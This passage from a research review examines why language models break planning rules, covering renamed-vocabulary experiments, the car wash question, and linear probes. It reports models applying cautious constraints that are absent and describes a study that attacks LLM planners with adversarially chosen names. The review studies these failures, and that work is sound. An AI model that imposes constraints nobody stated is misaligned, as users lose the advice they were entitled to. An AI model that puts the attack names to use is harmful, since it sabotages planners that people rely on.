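Li and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model, GPT-6.1 Terra, understood the rules. Given a correct layout as text, it correctly predicted the state of the board at all four later moments in 91% of cases. But on the same set of puzzles, only 23% of its own first layouts worked. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that play puzzle games. Giving the agents a card listing the rules raised the share of rules they could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels they completed only from 50% to 60%. Many failures therefore happen even when the model can state the rules or apply them to a finished plan.

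### Why the results disagree

Much of the gap between the two main studies comes from the age of the models. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o but also not a reasoning model, solved only 20 of the 360 competition tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months later, solved 205. Non-reasoning models did badly in both studies, so the results are more consistent than the headlines suggest. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models may behave differently from the ones they tested.

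*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that use software tools. After one chance to repair the plan, 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini.

Masud and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning alone by running the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off and then on. Its score rose from 30.9% to 80.3%. On problems that had a solution, wrong plans fell from 39.5% of answers to 14.5%, and false claims that the problem was impossible fell from 41% to 2%. Extra reasoning seems to bring smaller gains. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 58% to 63% between its medium and highest reasoning settings.

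Whether the input is PDDL or prose probably matters less. GPT-4.1 did badly with PDDL, which states every precondition exactly, while GPT-6.1 Sol made almost no mistakes with prose that stated its constraints clearly. GPT-4o's prose descriptions also listed what each action required, so missing information doesn't explain its illegal steps. Neither of the two main studies gave a model the same tasks in both forms, so they can't settle the question directly.

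Strong models do much better when they can look at the state and correct themselves. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of robot control and navigation tasks, most of them in simulation. When the researchers allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, its success on one set, RoboDojo, roughly tripled to 82%, because the model noticed failed actions and tried again. The agents built on GPT-4o could not retry because their first illegal action ended the run.

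Looking didn't always help GPT-6 Astra, which often struggled to tell whether an action had physically succeeded and could lose track of changes it had caused earlier, such as leaving a refrigerator open. On real robots, safety and mechanical limits also gave it fewer chances to retry.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. That test requires agents to explore an environment, work out how it behaves and correct course as they go, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model's first layout worked in only 19.5% of the hard railway puzzles, where it had to commit to the whole layout before any car moved. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that strong models are most likely to break rules in plans they can't try out along the way.

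## Does the everyday meaning of words pull plans away from the rules?

Familiar words mostly help language models plan, but they can also mislead them. In some experiments, models do worse when a word's everyday meaning or a fact about the real world conflicts with the rules of the problem. Most of these experiments measure correct answers rather than illegal steps, so they don't show how many rule violations these conflicts cause.

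### How to tell help from harm

In Blocksworld, the name "pick up" suggests much of the action's definition. A model can guess from the name alone that the hand must be empty beforehand and will be holding the block afterwards. A model that does worse without such names, as o1-preview did in Tyreworld, may do so only because it can no longer guess the rules from them.

A lower score after renaming doesn't rule out that familiar names also cause errors. Most Blocksworld rules agree with ordinary experience, but a few don't, so the names could prevent many errors while causing some others. The lower score would then mean only that they prevented more errors than they caused.

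An experimenter can set the everyday meaning of words against the rules by keeping the rules and choosing misleading names, such as "release" for picking up, or by keeping the familiar words and changing the rules or facts of the problem.

A fair test compares misleading names with meaningless ones, because both remove the help of the original names. If a model solved 90% of problems with ordinary names, 60% with meaningless names and 40% with misleading names, only the 20-point drop between meaningless and misleading names would be evidence that meaning misled the model. The 30-point drop between ordinary and meaningless names could come from losing helpful hints or from the awkwardness of the new names.

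### A step that life allows and the rules forbid

People can lift two stacked blocks together. Blocksworld forbids this, but early models still did it. In *NL2Plan*, Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024) gave GPT-4 a short description of Blocksworld and asked it to think step by step. The description included the rules that the robot arm may move only one block at a time and can't move a block that is under another. GPT-4 solved the easiest of three problems, but its plan for the next one moved a whole stack at once, and its plan for the hardest moved a block that had another on top.

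The same illegal step can have two different causes. Suppose C is on A, B stands alone, and the plan moves A onto B. If later steps treat C as still on A, the model has planned the everyday action of moving the whole stack. If they treat A as clear, or C as lying on the table, the model has probably lost track of C. An error described as moving "a stack" fits the first cause, but one described as moving "a lower block" could have either.

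Everyday habit seems an even likelier cause of the errors Gestrin and colleagues found when they tested a household robot with one gripper, because people do the same things without thinking. One problem listed a pizza as "not pickupable", but GPT-4's plan had the robot pick it up and put it in a pan. The description also said that the robot should handle small items on a flat surface, but in another problem the plan opened a lunch box while it was still in the fridge.

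But GPT-4 also broke rules where no everyday habit suggests the illegal move. In one domain, the task was to change a selected set of points in a network by swapping one point at a time, without ever having two selected points joined by a line. GPT-4 made an illegal move in all three problems, with both the original description and a reworded one. So a model can break rules even when they don't conflict with everyday experience, even if such a conflict was the cause in the pizza plan.

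GPT-4 could express the one-block rule but had trouble applying it while writing a plan. When Gestrin and colleagues had it translate the Blocksworld description into PDDL and left the planning to a classical planner, all three plans were valid.

### When the names mean nothing

In 1998, Drew McDermott added renamed domains to the International Planning Competition to check that the planners didn't rely on the names. Valmeekam and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 with Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed Blocksworld. One version uses ordinary words with unrelated meanings, such as "feast" for unstacking a block, and another uses random strings of letters and digits.

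The table shows how many of 600 problems GPT-4 solved when the prompt described them in English sentences.

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules and one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One solved example with the state written out at each step | 214 | 54 | not tested |

The prompts from Valmeekam and colleagues stated every restriction in plain sentences with the same structure in all three versions, so a system that worked from the rules alone would have scored the same each time. GPT-4 evidently got most of its success from the familiar words. The experiment can't establish whether those words also caused some of its 390 failures with ordinary names.

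In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. The problems were otherwise unchanged, including the length of the shortest plan. The model tested was Qwen 2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024.

With ordinary names, Qwen wrote valid plans for 27 of the 40 problems (67.5%). The count was 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three-quarters and 16 (40.0%) with all of them. Qwen attempted a plan every time. The 95% intervals for the first and last figures, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly. However, the same problems were used throughout, so the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests.

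Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. That must be broadly right, since nothing else changed, but it covers both the loss of useful hints and the difficulty of handling strange names. Some of the additional failures may not be rule violations. A plan failed if the model wrote a malformed line or used a name that was not in the renamed domain. Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop to malformed and inapplicable actions together, but only inapplicable actions break a rule.

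The set-up also gave the model little chance to compensate. Qwen could produce at most 2,048 tokens and had instructions to think through the state changes but output only the plan. Reasoning models in 2026 often write tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

In another part of the study, which used separately generated problems for each version, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones, again out of 40. The smaller Qwen 2.5-14B went from 40% on the ordinary problems to zero on the renamed ones. Debnath and colleagues say they can't account for this. Because the problems differed between versions, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of names, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the 27.5-point drop.

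The strongest models now depend little on familiar names. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer competition tasks when random strings replaced the names.

### When the names mean something else

Valmeekam and colleagues call their unrelated words "deceptive", but it is hard to see what illegal step the word "feast" would lead a model to take. GPT-4's scores also give little sign that the words misled it. With one solved example, it solved 26 problems with the deceptive words and 12 with random strings. If wrong meanings were more harmful than no meaning, it should have solved more problems with the random strings. Both scores are so close to zero, though, that there was little room for a further drop.

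A later study, *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), gives a clearer picture because its scores could vary more. It tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on Blocksworld with 15 alternative vocabularies. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the words. The model did worst when the new names described operations that undo each other, such as "open" and "close", or came from one coherent setting, such as a court case or a gardener's year. It did better with vocabularies that mixed unrelated ideas or used abstract philosophical terms.

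All of those names were wrong for Blocksworld, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that related words carry expectations about the order of actions. For instance, a gardener plants before harvesting, but the Blocksworld actions given those two names may have to happen in a different order. Unrelated words suggest no order, so the model may follow the stated rules more easily. The study gives a similar explanation, that the model has more trouble setting aside the words' original meanings when the words belong together.

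When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the problem as Blocksworld, translated the strings back into the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. With the other vocabularies, it never recognised Blocksworld and used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Meaningless names are therefore not always a neutral baseline, because they may let a model recall a familiar problem.

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) directly compared random English words with deceptive ones. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both reasoning models from 2025, on Blocksworld and two simple grid tasks. In Go To Object, an agent has to reach a particular object. In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a door. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 250 problems solved in one attempt. The last column shows results for a set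 of especially damaging names.

| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random words | Deceptive names | Most damaging names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 57 | 29 |
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 63 | 14 |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 70 | 16 |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |

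Go To Object provides the best evidence here that names can mislead models. Replacing the familiar names with random words lowered each model's score by only a few points, but deceptive names lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by another 37 points and o4-mini's by another 17. Results on the other two tasks are less consistent. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 did no worse with deceptive names than with random words, and o4-mini did much better (72% against 44%). In Unlock, deceptive names lowered one model's score and raised the other's.

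The most damaging names brought large drops almost everywhere. But these drops are weaker evidence about meaning than they appear, because the names may cause failures for reasons other than what they mean. For example, a model may mix up two names that look alike.

When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each name in Go To Object, it got most of them right, even in the vocabularies that had caused the most failures. After they rewrote the task using its guesses, it planned well. The model could therefore extract the information it needed from the prompt, but it didn't do so reliably when it also had to plan. Obadinma and Zhu suspect that interpreting the names and planning interfere with each other.

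### Familiar physics in an unfamiliar world

A test can avoid the problem of strange names by changing the rules and keeping ordinary language. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) does this with the laws of physics. Its tasks involve prediction rather than planning, but they test whether a model can reason by a world's own laws when it has learned different ones.

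In one of Zhang's worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), whereas in real physics it equals mass times acceleration (F = ma). Without friction, a real block keeps speeding up under a steady push. In the F = mv world, the block moves at full speed as soon as the push begins and stops the instant the push ends. The prompt gave twelve everyday observations without stating this law. The model had to infer the rules, write them out precisely, use them to make predictions and then review its work. Each stage ran in a new session that contained only the text from earlier stages.

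Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 inferred suitable rules in all five of their attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only one, and in the other four it reverted to F = ma even though the observations contradicted it. The models still made good numerical predictions in this world. In 45 predictions across the three models, Zhang found none that got the direction of change right but took the size of the change from real physics.

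That error was common in a second invented world, where every measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value each second. If a weight on a spring starts with a swing of 10 cm, its swing after 100 seconds is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm. The same rule applies to the temperature of a cup of liquid, the spin of a top and the orbit of a marble. All 60 of the models' numerical predictions about new situations had the right direction, but 23 (38%) had the wrong size.

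Most often, the model had wrongly applied the loss of 1% a second to energy and calculated the other quantities from that. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the energy shrank by 1% a second, the swing would shrink by only about half a percent a second and would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds. None of the observations mentioned energy. The models took it from real physics, where it is usually the right place to start.

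Some of these errors have a simpler cause. The models based their predictions on rules they had written themselves, and those rules were often faulty. But in three attempts, the rules passed every check and the model still failed at the prediction stage. Those cases resemble the planning failures, where a model has a correct rule but doesn't follow it.

Zhang also tested Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops because nobody is pushing it. Gemini again brought in modern ideas in four of five attempts. However, any mention of certain modern terms counted as a leak of modern physics, even when the model was rejecting the idea. One of Claude's attempts was marked as a leak because it said it would not slip in the standard answer about a falling feather. The differences between models are also uncertain, because each model had only five attempts in each world.

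### Famous puzzles made trivial

Models can also carry over a whole solution from a familiar problem. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

One of the puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, and the proof takes some ingenuity. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them become maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that they can all end up the same colour, but it adapted the argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned the pairing.

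Most models did much worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o's score fell from 75% to 20%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 94% to 63% and o3's from 88% to 74%. In about a fifth of cases, o1 gave a wrong answer that was almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy problems with the same logic but a different setting, to check that the models could handle them at all. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table shows some of the models' scores on these 64 problems, as the percentage correct.

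| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting. The logic is the same in the last two columns, so the gap between them measures how much the familiar puzzle misled each model. The gap was 19 points for GPT-4o. For o3 it was 5 points, or about three puzzles, which could be chance. These models are all old now, and reasoning models were already harder to mislead by 2025.

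This experiment closely matches the definition of a natural-language prior, because the models had learned from text to expect a certain answer and gave it even though the problem had changed. However, that expectation came from one particular puzzle, and few planning problems are as famous. The question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash can mislead models in a similar way, but its prompt doesn't state the rule that matters.

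### Misled, or only losing track?

The renaming results can also be explained without giving meaning a direct part. A model that plans step by step has to keep track of which facts are true, and strange names could make that harder whatever they mean. A random string usually takes up several tokens, and the model has to copy all of them correctly every time it uses the name. It may also confuse one string with another. The model would then take illegal steps because it had lost track of the facts.

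A different experiment by Malek and colleagues supports this. They asked models to pick the correct negation of a logical formula from four options, and varied the names in the formula. For the largest formulas, o1 was right 75% of the time with single letters, 80% with phrases about films and 62% with random strings of 20 characters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 82%, 82% and 68%. Single letters have no everyday meaning, but the models did about as well with them as with meaningful phrases. The long strings lowered accuracy. Malek and colleagues saw models shorten them to single letters while reasoning and make copying errors.

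The last row of the Mystery Blocksworld table is consistent with this. Showing GPT-4 an example with the state written out at each step helped more when the names were unrelated words. Its score with those names rose from 26 to 54, compared with a rise from 206 to 214 with ordinary names. GPT-4 still failed on more than 90% of the problems with unrelated words.

Losing track could therefore explain much of the drop in Mystery Blocksworld and in Debnath and colleagues' experiment. It is a weaker explanation for results in which all the replacement names were ordinary words. QwQ-32B's accuracy varied ninefold with the choice of words, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 94% with random words to 57% with deceptive ones in a task that needs little tracking. Losing track could still explain part of these differences, because related words such as "open" and "close" may be easier to mix up than unrelated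 ones. But it can't explain the results on the altered puzzles, which use plain language and require almost no tracking.

In planning, a validator could help separate the two explanations, because it reports which precondition each illegal step violated. If models lift stacks of blocks because people do, that error should make up a smaller share of illegal steps once the names no longer suggest blocks and hands. If models are only losing track of what is on top of what, its share should stay about the same or grow. The renaming experiments mostly report success rates, which can't show how that share changes.

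## What happens when the rule is left unstated?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because walking would leave the car behind. In planning terms, washing the car has the precondition that the car is at the car wash. The question doesn't state this precondition, so a model has to infer it.

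Days later, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. The usual reasons given for the wrong answer, walking, were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving, a higher rate than most of the models achieved.

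Some right answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with the car. On its first run, Perplexity's Sonar model recommended driving, with the explanation that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. When Wunderlich repeated the test, all ten of Sonar's answers included the same argument but recommended walking.

In a later informal run by Opper, the company that hosted Wunderlich's test, four newer models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5) all correctly chose driving. But by then people had discussed the question widely online, and Fable 5's answer called it "a classic trick question". A correct answer to the original wording is therefore now weak evidence that a model can find unstated constraints in general.

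### Does the constraint decide the answer or only nudge it?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how the distance and the constraint combine to produce an answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that researchers can read off the exact probability of each possible next word. After each question they added "Final:" and calculated a score:

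s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Here p(walk) and p(drive) are the probabilities of the two answers. The score is positive when "walk" is more probable and negative when "drive" is. Because the logarithm is natural, a score of 3 means that "walk" is about 20 times as probable as "drive" (e³ ≈ 20).

The next test varied the distance d to the destination from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in two situations. In the control, the user wants coffee, so walking makes sense when the coffee shop is near and driving when it is far. In the conflict situation, the user wants a car washed, so driving is right at every distance.

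If the constraint gates the decision, it settles the answer whatever the distance. The car wash curve should then be flat and always below zero. If the constraint is only one more consideration, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but sit lower by a roughly constant amount:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, where δ is negative

All seven models came much closer to the second pattern. The correlation r between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

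| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Average shift δ | r | Shortest tested distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 0.97 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 0.97 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 0.80 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 0.96 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.96 | 1 km |
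| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 0.94 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B has a score of 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, which makes "walk" about 4,400 times as probable as "drive" (e^8.4). For a car wash at the same distance, the score is 4.9 and the ratio is about 134. The need to bring the car cuts the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, but walking is still by far the more probable answer. Driving becomes the more probable answer at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for the coffee shop.

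GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee, and a modest shift was enough to change its answer. At 10 metres the constraint lowered its score by 3.0, slightly less than the 3.5 for Qwen3-32B. Its success did not carry over to Wunderlich's test, which used a different wording and asked for a reason, and where it chose driving in only one of ten runs.

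The correlations are less informative than they look, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The shift isn't always constant either, because for Qwen3-8B the gap between the curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9. The firmer result is that no model's car wash curve was flat, and six of the seven models recommended walking at short distances.

A constraint that only shifts a model's score can still produce the right answer if the shift is large. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase home, the two curves again had similar shapes, but the constraint shifted the score so far that four of the six models tested gave the right answer at every distance.

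This method scores a model's answer straight after the question, before the model can reason. Reasoning first may change the outcome. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a similar question in consumer chatbots and found that every GPT model tested in ChatGPT failed with its thinking mode off, while all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. These results are only suggestive because they come mostly from single runs.

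### The constraints that models miss

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested 14 models on 500 everyday prompts. In 142 of these, an unstated constraint rules out an option that seems better because it is nearby, cheap or has some other obvious attraction. The models did much worse when the constraint concerned where an object had to be.

| Type of unstated constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
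| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural: a required step or time window is missed | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the chosen means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: some other precondition is false | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

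On presence constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.4 61% and Llama 4 Scout 29%. These constraints may be difficult because people rarely write down that a car has to be at the car wash, whereas they often mention closing times. Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Models also did better when the misleading cue was weaker. Nineteen scenarios had strong, medium and weak versions of the cue, such as a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one. This agrees with the distance experiment and with the idea of a natural-language prior, which would predict that models give a wrong answer more often when it sounds more ordinary.

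Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one of the distance experiments, the user has a flat tyre and the expected answer is to drive 80 metres to the tyre shop. Yet in the table's last example, driving on a flat tyre counts as breaking a precondition.

### Constraints that models apply when they are absent

Most tests of this kind include only questions in which the hidden constraint matters. For example, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers, including one about whether to walk or drive to the lot to return a rental car. The best model scored 80.3%. A model could do well on such walk-or-drive questions by noticing that the car is needed, or by always recommending driving.

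To tell these apart, Li, Zhang and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 question pairs. The two questions in each pair differ by a small edit that removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A pair was included only if human raters agreed on the preferred action in both versions.

For each pair, p_A is the probability that the model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the constraint applies. p_R is the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit removes the constraint. The model's selectivity is the difference:

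S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so its selectivity S is 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action gets every constrained question right, but its p_A and p_R are both 1, so S = 0.

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The table shows seven of them, with the human raters for comparison.

| Model | p_A (constraint applies) | p_R (constraint removed) | Selectivity S |
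|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint but applied 18% of absent ones, which put it fourth in selectivity. GPT-5.4 missed 8% of real constraints and applied 31% of absent ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, whose score is probably too high because their own ratings were used to choose which pairs to include.

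Presence constraints are the only group in which models missed the constraint more often than they applied it when it was absent. Averaged over the ten models, the rates were 27% and 19%. When a presence constraint applied, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in only 47% of its answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. The car wash question belongs to this group, so it is a poor guide to unstated constraints in general.

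These results count against the simplest version of Wang and colleagues' explanation, that a model follows whatever sounds natural and ignores the rule. That version predicts missed constraints, but not that a model will recommend transport suited to a couch when the user has only a lamp. A broader version could account for this, since a model might have learned from text that people usually collect furniture by car, or that cautious advice is safer. But "training on natural language" could then explain errors in either direction, so anyone using that explanation would need to say in advance which error to expect.

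The way researchers score answers can also create false evidence of over-application. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the CORE-100 answers and showed it a description of the original constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free questions as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The scores in the table avoid this problem because a simple program extracted each model's choice of A or B.

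The choice of judge matters when comparing studies. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used Qwen3-32B as a judge and found that Claude Opus 4.6 got about 40% of constraint-free questions wrong, more than twice its error rate on CORE-100. Both the judge and the questions differed from those used for CORE-100, so the judge may explain only part of the gap. Paired questions are also important for judging prompts that raise accuracy on the car wash question, because a prompt can do this just by making a model more cautious.

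### Salience bias

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure they call "salience bias", in which noticeable but irrelevant details, especially numbers, lead a model to calculate an answer and overlook that the task can't work. Their July 2026 benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 such requests.

In one of them, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel that is open at the bottom. The request includes the distance, the walking speed, the load limit and the cost per trip, and the question is how many trips the job will take. The right response is that the sand will run out of the funnel. Other requests involve paying at a supermarket with amusement park tokens, or studying to raise the score on an exam that is already over.

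Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, pointing out the problem and declining the calculation in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models did so in less than 30%. These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tried the requests on strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept those that fooled them.

Models often recognised the trap and did the calculation anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5% of cases and GLM-5.1 in 44.0%. Wu and colleagues say that GLM-5.1 did the calculation 86% of the time after recognising the trap, but they leave out the cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those lowers the figure to roughly 56%. The benchmark also counts an answer as a failure if it warns the user about the funnel and then works out the trips, though some users might be content with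 that answer.

Wu and colleagues then returned to the cases where four of the models had noticed the problem but complied. They removed the task and asked only whether the impossible premise was feasible. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. The evidence supports this only for cases where the model had already shown that it knew. The same test was not run on cases where the model never mentioned the problem, so some of those failures could still come from missing knowledge.

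Models also did worse on requests with more numbers. That fits salience bias, but the requests differed in other ways, so the extra numbers may not be the cause. A stronger test would add and remove numbers within the same request. SaliTrap also has no matching requests with feasible premises, so we can't tell from its scores whether a model that avoids the traps would refuse sensible tasks too.

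When models knowingly comply, something other than plausible language seems to influence them. Developers train chat models to be helpful, so a model may do a pointless calculation because the user asked for it. In the car wash question, by contrast, the user has no stake in either answer.

### From everyday advice to plans with written rules

A model given a full list of rules doesn't have to identify them itself, and this makes a large difference to its accuracy. In another version of the CORE-100 questions, Li, Zhang and colleagues added a clause that stated the prerequisite without giving the answer, for example, that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98% and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's grey cover, had almost no effect.

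For a single decision, stating the constraint prevents most of the misses. A longer plan also requires the model to track the state, which the car wash question doesn't test.

The distinction between gating and nudging probably carries over. In a formal planning problem, every precondition is a gate. If a language model treats a written precondition as one consideration among several, it could still choose a step that violates the precondition when that step seems natural enough. The forbidden-word experiments in *Semantic Gravity Wells* suggest this. But none of these studies repeated the distance experiment with the constraint written into the prompt. Doing so would show whether a stated rule keeps the score below zero at every distance or only lowers the curve further.

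Models probably over-apply rules when planning too, but planning tests can easily miss it. A model that invents a rule may still write a valid plan, as o1-preview did in Grippers. An invented rule is easier to notice when it leads a model to declare a solvable problem impossible. GPT-6.1 Sol occasionally did this on the Bangla planning problems, though the cause may have been something else, such as faulty arithmetic.

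Unstated constraints remain a problem when a task has many steps. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements, such as those about privacy or the risk of catastrophic damage. Agents could discover these requirements by exploring their surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the tasks. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether the agents failed to discover a requirement or discovered it but didn't act on it.

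A validator can't catch violations of a constraint that is missing from its rules. If the PDDL description of the car wash leaves out the precondition that the car must be there, the validator will accept the plan to walk.

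## Does a model represent that a step is illegal when it writes it?

A written plan doesn't show why the model broke a rule. In the three-block problem, for example, a model writes "pick up A" while C is on top of A. The model may not have represented the step as illegal. It may also have represented the step as illegal but written it anyway because "pick up A" was such a natural continuation. Or it may have applied the rule correctly to the wrong situation because it had lost track of where C was.

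These accounts predict different things about the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token. The table shows what the activations should contain under each account just before the model writes "pick up A".

| Account | "C is on A" | "Picking up A is illegal" |
|---|---|---|
| The model never represented the rule | Present | Absent |
| Something outweighed the rule | Present | Present |
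| The model lost track of the state | Absent or wrong | Absent |

The o1 study's explanation is that a forbidden step still seems plausible as language. This fits best with the model representing the rule but something else outweighing it.

### What a linear probe can show

Researchers look for such information with linear probes. They run the model on many examples for which they know the answer, such as whether a step is legal, and record the activations at one layer. If h is the list of activations, the probe calculates

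p(legal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. Because a probe does little more than compute a weighted sum, accurate classification of new examples suggests that the activations probably held the information in a simple form.

Even when a probe finds this information, the model's later layers may not use it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models. The probe may also have detected something correlated with legality rather than legality itself. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), probes perfectly separated legal board positions from impossible ones, but partly because the two groups differed in simple counts.

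A probe can also seem more informative than it is. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of a recipe. The probes beat a baseline of 65%, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. But a predictor that used only how often the model avoided each ingredient scored 77.4%, and the best probes barely beat that. Asking the model what it would leave out gave more accurate predictions than any probe.

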